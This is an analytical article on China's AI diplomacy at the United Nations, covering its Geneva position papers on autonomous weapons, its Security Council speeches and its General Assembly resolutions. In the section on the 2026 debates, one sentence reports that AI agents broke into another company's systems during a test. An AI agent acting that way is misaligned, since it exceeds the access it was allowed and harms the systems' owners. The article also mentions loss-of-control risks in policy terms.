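# China's AI diplomacy at the United Nations: from military AI papers in Geneva to the Security Council and General Assembly

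## China's papers on military AI in Geneva, 2016 to 2022

China has discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence with other governments at the United Nations since the mid-2010s. For years it did so mainly in arms control talks in Geneva on what campaigners call "killer robots". It later addressed AI more broadly, speaking to the Security Council in New York in July 2023 and leading a General Assembly resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build their own AI. How much of this was new depends on what China had already written in Geneva, in five documents between December 2016 and November 2022.

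### What each forum can decide

China submitted its Geneva papers to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The rules are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every fifth year, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The treaty had 125 parties in 2018. They included all five permanent members of the Security Council, as noted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Since 2014 the parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to any interested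 state despite its name, took over these talks in 2017.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block what a majority wants. In August 2019, for instance, Russia and the United States opposed proposals to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, calling the idea "premature". Human Rights Watch, in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), complained about this power to block, and said that the texts which survive tend towards the lowest common denominator. Consensus also lets a government speak in favour of a treaty knowing that another state will block it.

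The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can make decisions that every UN member must carry out, including sanctions, and it can authorise force. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. China shares this veto with only four other members, whereas in the CCW every party can block a decision. The Council also holds debates that end without a decision, and speeches in those debates create no obligations.

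Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but those on questions the UN Charter treats as important need two-thirds. Drafts go first to a committee, such as the First Committee for disarmament and security or the Second for economic matters. On subjects like AI the Assembly can only make recommendations, so it can adopt a resolution that the great powers oppose but can't force them to comply. Gerald Mako reports in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that in November 2025, 156 states in the First Committee backed a resolution calling for urgent work on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and either could have blocked it alone in the CCW.

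### The 2016 paper and the blinding-laser model

China submitted its first position paper on autonomous weapons to the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. The *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), a non-binding statement of China's views, began with the problem of definition. It said that states had no agreed definition of these weapons and that most states denied they existed. China wanted states to settle what counts as autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what part a human must play. It rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners favoured, as too vague.

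The legal passage is harsher than anything China wrote on the subject later. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to hold back from attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. China doubted that LAWS could meet the first requirement and said flatly that they could not meet the second. It also thought it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use. Many states review the legality of new weapons before fielding them, but China did not think this would be enough, because the reviews differ from state to state and are not binding. It also warned that such weapons would make war cheaper and so more frequent. It therefore supported a new, legally binding protocol on "the use of LAWS" and named the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as its model.

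The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is the usual example of states banning a weapon before it came into general use. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or make them. It also does not cover lasers with another military purpose that blind someone incidentally. A protocol on LAWS that followed the same pattern would let a state keep developing weapons it had promised not to use.

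### Five characteristics, all of them required

China supplied its own definition in a second position paper, for the GGE meeting of April 2018. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, examined it that month; Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, listed the characteristics by which China proposed to recognise a LAWS:

1. Lethality.
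2. Autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet China's definition. For example, a soldier might launch a small drone towards a town to find and kill armed men, with image-recognition software picking the targets and nobody approving individual strikes. This would ordinarily be called an autonomous weapon, but it falls outside China's definition if the soldier can call it back by radio, because termination is then possible. Without the radio, it would still fall outside because it looks for armed men and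 does not kill regardless of target. Even if the software were also so poor that the drone fired at everyone it met, the drone would not meet the definition if the software stayed as installed at the factory, because it would not evolve.

That leaves a machine that nobody can stop, that kills indiscriminately, and that teaches itself things its makers never foresaw. Few commanders would want one, and Kania thought it unlikely that the Chinese military would unleash fully autonomous weapons, given how much its command culture prizes central control. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this machine would prohibit little that is lawful now. Kania worried that such a ban would implicitly legitimise everything short of it. She also found a much broader definition in the Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary, one that would easily include the drone over the town.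 It describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. According to extracts in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates denied that the definition was narrow and argued that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This answers the criticism that the definition describes unrealistic weapons, but it does not explain why a weapon without oversight must also be indiscriminate and able to teach itself before a ban would apply.

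### A ban on use, but not on development

Kania noticed that China had dropped its call for a protocol from the 2018 paper. China instead asked for full consideration of how general legal norms apply to LAWS, and cautioned against any "prejudged outcome" that might hold back AI technology. On 13 April, the last day of the same meeting, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate and conclude a new CCW protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked what this covered, China replied that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production, according to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the week. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries in favour of a ban, which now stood at 26.

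On this point China differed from the other permanent members of the Security Council. At that meeting, Britain, France, Russia and the United States all rejected any move to negotiate new law, as did Israel. Kania reported that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the Chinese statement. She suspected that Beijing was keeping its options open while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, where the public is more sensitive about the subject.

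Whatever its motive, China's decision to limit the proposed ban to use was consistent with its 2016 position, when it also wrote of a protocol on "use". The blinding-laser protocol that it took as its model doesn't ban building or stockpiling either. Under such a ban, a state could lawfully build and stockpile the weapons, and a breach would come to light only in war. Human Rights Watch added in 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a treaty since April 2018. Qiao-Franco and Bode, writing later, describe China as "repeatedly supporting a legal ban" while promoting a narrow understanding of what the ban would cover. They trace this ambivalence to a pull between Chinese actors in diplomacy, defence, science and the economy, while Kania presents China as more calculating. The two readings are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect that the ban China had in mind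 would constrain its own programmes.

### The position paper of December 2021

At the Sixth Review Conference, China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole, which also includes software for sifting intelligence or advising commanders. Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, presented a new paper on 13 December 2021. The state news agency Xinhua quoted him as calling it China's first proposal on regulating military AI, and the first of its kind in the CCW.

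In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made requests of all states under eight headings. Under strategic security, it asked them, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI and not to seek "absolute military advantage", to avoid miscalculation and escalation. Under military policy, it accepted that countries will develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but insisted that they must never use military AI "to start a war or pursue hegemony". In Chinese diplomatic language, hegemony means a great power's domination of other states, and the term is usually aimed at the United States. China also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

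The next four headings concern the weapons and the people who build and operate them. Under law and ethics, China restated the duty to comply with humanitarian law and asked states to reduce civilian casualties. It also asked them to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which leaves each country or region with its own standard. Under technological security, China used its firmest wording, saying that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", but it asked only for efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. On research and development, it wanted self-restraint, trained operators, human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, and final responsibility to rest with a human. Under risk management, it proposed "tiered and categorized regulation" and steps against proliferation, and warned against premature use of technologies with serious consequences.

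The last two sections cover much more than weapons. On rule-making, China favoured an open, multilateral process leading to a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. On international cooperation, it asked developed countries to help developing ones strengthen their capacity to govern AI, and opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Those phrases were part of an ongoing dispute with the United States, which had blacklisted the Chinese AI company SenseTime in 2019, requiring American firms to get licences to export to it. On 10 December 2021, three days before Li spoke, the United States also banned American investment in the company. China repeated its objection to hegemony, its appeal on behalf of developing countries and its complaint about national security in speeches in New York from July 2023 onwards,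 a year and a half after making them in Geneva.

The paper proposes no ban and offers no definition. It does not use the words "autonomous weapons" or mention the protocol that China had supported in 2016. China wanted a universal regime but proposed no timetable, no negotiating body and no way for states to verify one another's compliance.

### Empty words or a commitment to human control

The technology news site The Next Web called the paper "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), and said it did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That is unfair, because the paper's sentence on human control would rule out at least some of these machines if states followed it. The headline is harder to dispute, since China had made no promises about what it would build.

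Megha Pardhi, a research analyst writing in Asia Times, judged that Beijing was probably talking about regulation because it feared it could not catch up with others or lacked confidence in its own capabilities. She also thought that the paper's many caveats would make effective rules difficult to write. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, emphasized Beijing's wish to present itself as a responsible international player by opening the discussion. Either motive may be real, but neither determines the proposals' merit, since even a country that wants limits on an arms race because it expects to lose has a good reason to want them.

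Chinese state media gave the paper its warmest reception. A commentary in China Daily took it as proof of a responsible attitude and highlighted the demand that weapon systems remain under human control. The American research organisation CNA quoted the same demand in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) without judging it. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute more than four years later, credited China's delegates with consistently and clearly maintaining that these weapons must stay under human control. But he also found that this position leaves considerable room for interpretation, and he read it as a better fit for a human who supervises a weapon and can step in than for one who approves each attack. The commitment is real in that China has kept repeating it, but it is much less clear what it requires of an engineer or an officer, and a position paper gives other states no way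 to hold China to it.

### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China returned to autonomous weapons in August 2022 with a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) for the GGE. It now proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems and regulating "acceptable" ones. The paper defines unacceptable systems by the five characteristics of 2018, repeated almost word for word. This time China made it explicit that a system must meet all of them. States could consider a legal instrument, again modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, against systems "with all of the five characteristics". Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous, but humans always control them and can suspend them at any moment. They also comply with the humanitarian rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

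Some weapons would fall into neither class. A missile might, for example, pick its own targets and be impossible to recall, but attack only tanks and never learn anything new. The proposed ban would not cover it, because it lacks two of the five characteristics. It would not be in the acceptable class either, because nobody could suspend it. China's paper gives no rule for such weapons, which are likely to include many of the hard cases. China did ask for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and it added that the classification should not prejudge the definition of LAWS.

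China proposed that countries mostly regulate acceptable weapons themselves. They "should decide on their own specific measures", it wrote, and could exchange information through case studies and workshops. China opposed general prohibitions. It described a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to an attack, and argued that a weapon may be autonomous at some of these stages without causing indiscriminate harm. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly itself without killing anybody. A broad ban could therefore damage legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology.

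China's tone changed considerably between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 it held that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions and would make wars more frequent. In 2022 it said LAWS could be "a tool to maintain national security", and wrote that military AI should help to protect civilians and reduce casualties among soldiers. The term LAWS had no settled meaning in 2016, so the two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. Still, China had earlier raised its doubts about the whole category, and by 2022 they no longer applied to most of it. China kept its legal proposal but weakened it to something states "could consider", and limited it to a kind of machine that hardly anyone would build.

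### From weapons to AI ethics

Three months later, on 16 November 2022, China submitted a paper on a different subject, the ethical governance of AI, to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties (Xinhua, 2022). Two weeks after that, the release of ChatGPT made AI a topic for foreign ministries around the world.

In this paper China (2022) made recommendations to governments on regulation, research and development, use, and international cooperation, none of which mentions weapons. China asked governments to set up ethics reviews and early-warning systems, to plan for worst cases, and to make developers keep AI "always under the control of humans". It also wanted developers to improve the quality of their data, guard against biased algorithms and make their systems easier to explain. It wanted users of AI products to get privacy protection, and compensation when things go wrong. The CCW has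 no authority over most of this, since its parties only make rules about weapons.

China presented the paper as a sequel to the one of December 2021, and asked of software companies and ministries much of what it had earlier asked of armies. The paper repeated the call for "tiered and categorized" management and the warning against premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. It also restated China's complaint about technology more sharply, opposing "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". China asked for an international agreement on AI ethics with wide participation, but one that fully respects the different ways in which countries govern AI.

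Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning publicised the paper in Beijing the next day, as Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. Within the week, Zeng (2022) published a favourable commentary, *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, which emphasised the paper's call for a global consensus built on mutual respect. China continued its work in Geneva when it took the wider subject to New York. In a working paper of November 2025, China (2025) still referred the CCW's parties to its papers on military AI and on ethics, and described the CCW as the most appropriate forum for discussing LAWS.

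## The Security Council speech of July 2023 and its successors

The Security Council debated AI on 18 July 2023, eight months after China's ethics paper. Britain held the Council's monthly rotating presidency, and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the debate. The United Nations, in *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, called it the Council's first formal meeting on the subject. China had hosted an informal meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, before generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) became popular. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

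The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), contains all three briefings. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, and wanted states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that work without human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. He urged governments to learn to test AI systems, and named China's new rules on generative AI among the policies that already relied on testing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, giving what he called his personal view, went further than either of them, saying that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He suggested that the Council set up a working group.

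Some members doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject. Russia called attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial", and Brazil preferred the General Assembly. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not share these doubts and proposed that the Council study how AI is used in conflicts and what effects it has.

### Zhang Jun's five principles

Zhang called AI a "double-edged sword" whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it. He mentioned privacy, false information, inequality and lost jobs, but the danger to international peace that he singled out was misuse by terrorists and extremists. He then set out five principles:

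1. **Ethics first.** AI should serve people, and governments need norms and laws to "prevent that technology from running away from us like a wild horse". Each country may build a system of governance that suits its own conditions.
2. **Safety and controllability.** States should set up warning and response mechanisms and ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". Humans must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". Leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what, and avoid risky technologies that may have serious consequences.
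3. **Fairness and inclusiveness.** Developing countries should have equal access to AI products and services, and more say in decisions about them.
4. **Openness and inclusiveness.** Researchers, companies and governments should cooperate across borders. Zhang opposed "exclusive clubs" and "decoupling", the cutting of technological and economic ties.
5. **Peaceful use.** AI should serve development and the UN's peace work, and states should follow a responsible defence policy.

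He wanted the UN to play a "central coordinating role" while states worked out guiding principles. He told Guterres that many of his proposals "deserve our study", but did not endorse the new body or the 2026 deadline.

### Military and technological hegemony

Zhang used the word "hegemony" twice, about different things. Under the fifth principle, he said that all countries should "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony" and oppose its use against another state's sovereignty or territory. He stated this as a general rule and accused nobody of breaking it.

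In the other passage, under the third principle, Zhang said that "certain developed countries, in seeking technological hegemony", were building "exclusive small clubs" and using various pretexts to "maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries". He spoke in Chinese, and another English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has "a certain developed country" in the singular, which leaves little doubt that he meant the United States. The state newspaper China Daily listed his five principles and his objection to military hegemony but left out this accusation.

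Zhang named no policy, but the obvious candidate was the export controls that the United States introduced on 7 October 2022. They barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making advanced chips, without an American licence. They also covered some chips made abroad with American technology, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of such chips, so the controls affected China's civilian AI companies as well as its army. The American government said China would use the chips for advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. By July 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own limits on chip-making machines, which may explain the plural "countries" in the UN record.

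Jeffrey DeLaurentis spoke for the United States immediately after Zhang. He did not answer the charge about technology, but promoted an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI and said, "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people." He did not name China either, but a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*, put this warning next to Zhang's in its opening sentence. Japan's minister had made a similar point earlier, saying that AI should not be "a tool for rulers", while Zhang had not mentioned human rights.

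### What was new since the 2021 paper

Zhang cited China's two Geneva papers, on military AI and on ethics, as evidence of its responsible attitude. Much of his speech came from them.

| Theme | Paper of December 2021 | Speech of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemony | States must not use military AI "to start a war or pursue hegemony" | States should not use AI to seek "military hegemony"; some developed countries seek "technological hegemony" |
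| Human control | Weapon systems "must be under human control", with efforts to let humans suspend them | No "autonomous machine killing", and a "pause button" for AI in general |
| Developing countries | Help with governing AI | Equal access to AI itself, and more "decision-making power" |
| Technology barriers | Against "man-made barriers" and "overstretching the notion of national security" | Against "technological barriers" and "exclusive small clubs" |
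| Who makes the rules | A "universal international regime" based on broad consensus, with regard for national ethical norms | Guiding principles worked out under UN coordination, with national systems suited to "national conditions" |

Zhang's language on technology was sharper than that of the 2021 paper, but only partly new. China's ethics paper of November 2022, which came a month after the export controls, had already objected to "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction". Zhang added the label "technological hegemony" and used it in front of the American delegation.

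Zhang left out most of what China's 2021 paper had said about the conduct of war, including its calls for armies to obey humanitarian law, reduce civilian casualties, prevent proliferation and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". He also put the duty to avoid risky technologies on leading companies, whereas the paper had addressed states. He added terrorism, false information and jobs, which suited a debate on AI in general.

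Zhang's wording on autonomous weapons was much broader than China's position in Geneva. Taken literally, a world without "autonomous machine killing" would have no drones that select and kill their own targets, even if a soldier could call them back. Yet eleven months earlier China had proposed to ban only weapons that had all five characteristics on its list. Zhang did not say which version he meant, and a Council speech did not oblige China to reconcile the two.

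The two texts differ most on loss of control over AI itself. In 2021 China was concerned with weapons and an operator's ability to suspend them. Zhang said that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries", and asked states to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". His warning covers civilian systems too, and resembles some researchers' worry that a very capable AI might escape its makers' control. There were precedents in Geneva. China's 2018 definition included a weapon that learns in ways "exceeding human expectations", and in the ethics paper China asked developers to keep AI under human control. Zeng had tried to explain how people could lose control an hour or so before Zhang spoke, but Zhang didn't, and he never mentioned extinction. A "pause button" would work only if people noticed the danger in time and the system still responded.

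### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping turned these principles into a programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative. He announced it in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure scheme. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before.

The Initiative, which like the position papers is not binding, restated Zhang's principles and gave more detail on how to carry them out. China proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and managing them in tiers, an idea from its Geneva papers that Zhang had left out. It wanted developers to share AI technology on open-source terms. It supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which went further than Zhang's polite reply to Guterres. It also called on suppliers of AI products to respect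 the sovereignty and laws of the countries they served.

China later acted mainly on the parts of the speech about developing countries. Two years later, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu listed the results in the Council: the General Assembly resolution on capacity-building that China led in 2024, a conference and an action plan in 2025, a proposed global organisation for AI cooperation, and 200 training programmes for developing countries. He did not list any shared safety test or arrangement for stopping a dangerous system.

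### Fu Cong's speeches of 2024

Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, spoke in October 2024 at a Council meeting on scientific developments. Fu (2024), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, called for human control in more absolute terms than Zhang had, saying that "AI must be kept under human control at all times". He also brought humanitarian law back into China's argument. He said the fighting in Gaza and Lebanon had shown what AI-driven algorithms could do to civilians, and that states must condemn uses of technology that break the law.

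Fu gave more room to the dispute with the United States. He complained, as China had in 2021, of countries "overstretching the concept of national security", and attacked the "small yard and high fence", American officials' phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. He was "particularly worried" that such divisions would do more harm to international peace than the risks of the technology itself, a comparison Zhang had not made. But his evidence was mostly economic: disrupted supply chains, wider development gaps and slower technical progress.

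The United States chaired the next meeting on AI, on 19 December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that repressive regimes were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents, according to the United Nations transcript. Fu again called AI a double-edged sword and said he wanted it to be "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control", according to the UN Security Council record. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that he also said AI was not a pie for a small group to divide among themselves. He opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and the imposition of rules on others. As in October, he objected to restrictions on who may buy chips, but he now also objected to who writes the rules for AI.

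### Ma Zhaoxu in September 2025

China sent a more senior speaker, Ma, to the high-level debate that South Korea convened on 24 September 2025. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Ma called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable". He asked states to prevent "lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention", and asked "major countries in particular" to be prudent with military AI. The request to major countries came almost directly from the 2021 paper, which he cited by name. He also spoke of respect for "human dignity, rights and interests", which Zhang had not mentioned in his speech.

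Ma repeated the complaints about decoupling, national security and high fences, but neither he nor Fu, speaking in October 2024, used the word "hegemony". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), was milder still. It included his opposition to "unilateralism and protectionism" but left out his remarks on high fences and autonomous weapons.

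The American position had changed much more than China's. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, spoke next and said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation. In 2023 DeLaurentis had welcomed continued discussion in the Council, including discussion of when it should act against governments that misuse AI. China could now present itself as the defender of a UN role without having changed its own position much.

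### The debates of 2026

France called another high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, two months after AI agents from the American company OpenAI had broken into another company's systems during a test. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the Council, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio wanted governments to license the most advanced AI. According to Shang and Tan's Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to press the pause button. He meant halting development, whereas Zhang's button in 2023 was for stopping a system in an emergency. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the meeting as an American rejection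 of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance.

Fu's contribution was more practical than Zhang's, judging by the state television account in Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He spoke of risks within AI itself and risks from its use, and asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. On weapons, he wanted humans always to keep the final decision, and opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians. He also opposed technology blocs on safety grounds, arguing that rival groups would split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems. He said countries should be free to choose their own AI suppliers. That freedom would also suit Chinese companies looking for customers abroad.

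Two months later, on 24 November, the Council debated conflict resolution in an age of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Guterres told ambassadors "killer robots must have no place in our future". Fu warned that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, but Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) gave more space to his defence of every country's right to peaceful technology. He again opposed stretching the concept of national security, building technological barriers and using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, as China had in its 2021 paper.

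## The General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and what followed

China complained about restrictions on technology in the General Assembly before it did so in the Security Council. In autumn 2021 it submitted a draft resolution on the "peaceful uses" of technology to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee adopted the draft on 3 November, twenty months before Zhang's speech and a few weeks before China presented its paper on military AI in Geneva.

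### The peaceful-uses resolutions

The idea of a right to peaceful uses comes from arms control treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for recognition of their right to civilian nuclear technology. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons contain similar bargains. Exporting countries also formed groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which sensitive goods to control. Developing countries have long complained that these controls also block equipment they need for ordinary purposes.

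China built its resolution on that complaint. The text, published in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persisted and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the problem. It also recognised every state's right to trade equipment and materials and to share scientific knowledge as fully as possible for peaceful purposes. The nuclear treaty contains nearly the same right, but only for nuclear energy, whereas China's resolution covers every kind of technology.

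The main request is weaker than this suggests. It urges states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so a government that considers its export controls lawful does not need to change them.

The General Assembly adopted a second version on 7 December 2022, two months after the United States introduced its controls on AI chips, but the text repeated the complaint about exports almost unchanged. China strengthened the complaint in 2024. The draft in the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) refers to "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to member states in general, "especially developing countries". It also objects to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and to attempts to impose them through the exporters' groups. China softened its position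 on the groups themselves, asking only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", whereas the earlier versions had called for them to be open to every state.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2024: paragraph on export restrictions | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2024: paragraph on further dialogue | 94 | 53 | 17 |
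| First Committee, 6 November 2024: whole text | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

According to UN voting records, China gained 27 votes in the General Assembly between 2021 and 2024, but the number of opposing votes did not fall. Part of the gain came from higher attendance, with 19 more states taking part in the 2024 vote. Eight fewer states abstained. The opponents in 2024 included the United States, every member of the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

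The passage on exports had the least support in the separate committee votes. Brazil and Singapore abstained on it and then voted for the resolution as a whole. So did Iran, which is under heavy sanctions. India voted against the passage and abstained on the whole text. Mexico, Chile and the Philippines abstained on both. Many developing countries wanted access to technology without taking China's side on export controls.

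None of the three versions mentions AI, although an AI chip is plainly "equipment" and has both civilian and military uses. Chinese officials linked the resolution to AI in 2026, when they submitted it a fourth time. The First Committee adopted it at the end of October. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, quoted by Yicai, called the resolution a priority in carrying out Xi's Global Security Initiative. The full Assembly adopted it on 3 December, New York time. The next day, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that AI was widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and that nobody wanted a technological "iron curtain" of export controls. He said the resolution had again passed with a high vote, Xinhua reported, but gave no figures.

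### Two resolutions on civilian AI

The United States led the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, number 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, number 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024). Neither resolution is binding, and both deal only with civilian AI.

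The American resolution is the broader of the two. Its stated aim is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the service of development, and it asks governments to encourage developers to test systems for risks before release and monitor them for problems afterwards. It also supports ways of labelling AI-generated material. It asks states to stop using AI systems that can't be operated in line with human rights law. A government could apply that to its surveillance of its own citizens, but the resolution doesn't provide for anyone to check. China News Service, a state news agency, reported in March that the resolution required AI to be human-centred.

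China's resolution is mainly about how countries should help one another. It resolves "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", an aim the American text shares. It calls on governments to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology to developing countries, and to give those countries more say in how the world governs AI. It also warns of AI's dangers, Lederer notes. But it contains much less than the American text about testing AI systems or limiting their use. Fu Cong, who presented it, called the two resolutions complementary. He said the American one was "more general" and China's was about "capacity-building", meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs for AI.

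In a passage on trade, the Chinese text calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, from design to use. Chinese officials usually shorten this to an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. On the day the text was adopted, Fu applied this wording to a US Treasury proposal, made ten days earlier, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, and called on Washington to lift them.

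The United States could support the phrase anyway, because it doesn't mention exports, chips or investment. American officials can argue that their controls don't discriminate because they are security measures against military use. Other states could also use the phrase against China, which blocks many foreign internet services and requires companies to register AI products before offering them to the public. Five months later, China stated the same grievance explicitly in the peaceful-uses resolution, and 53 states voted against it. China found 34 other sponsors for that text in 2024, and four times as many for the AI resolution.

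Adoption without a vote means that no delegation insisted on one. Any member can ask for a recorded vote, so the United States and its allies evidently preferred to let the Chinese text through, as China had done for the American text. Some of the 193 members may still have disliked parts of the text or interpreted them differently, and a government can join a consensus and then explain its objections. Without a vote count, the record doesn't distinguish enthusiastic supporters from countries that merely stayed silent. Sponsorship is better evidence of support because a state has to put its name to the draft, but it doesn't commit anyone to spend money.

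Fu's career connects the Assembly resolutions with the Geneva papers. Lederer notes that Fu headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department from 2018 to 2022. During those years, China wrote its paper on military AI and submitted the first peaceful-uses resolution. On the day the Assembly adopted the capacity-building text, Fu told reporters that military AI was also very important and that China was taking part in the talks in Geneva.

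### The action plan, the scientific panel and the dialogue

China followed its resolution with an action plan, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented in New York in September 2024. The plan offers developing countries help with digital infrastructure, research, training and data. Its most specific promise was ten training and seminar programmes by the end of 2025. Ma Zhaoxu gave the Security Council a far higher figure, 200 training programmes, in September 2025. But the number of programmes is weak evidence that the participating countries can now build or regulate AI, and their engineers still need chips and electricity at home.

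In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A group of friends is an informal group of UN delegations that discuss a subject and coordinate their positions. More than 80 countries sent representatives to the first meeting. The group gives China a regular audience of developing countries in New York, with an African country as co-chair. It has no budget to distribute and cannot make decisions for the UN.

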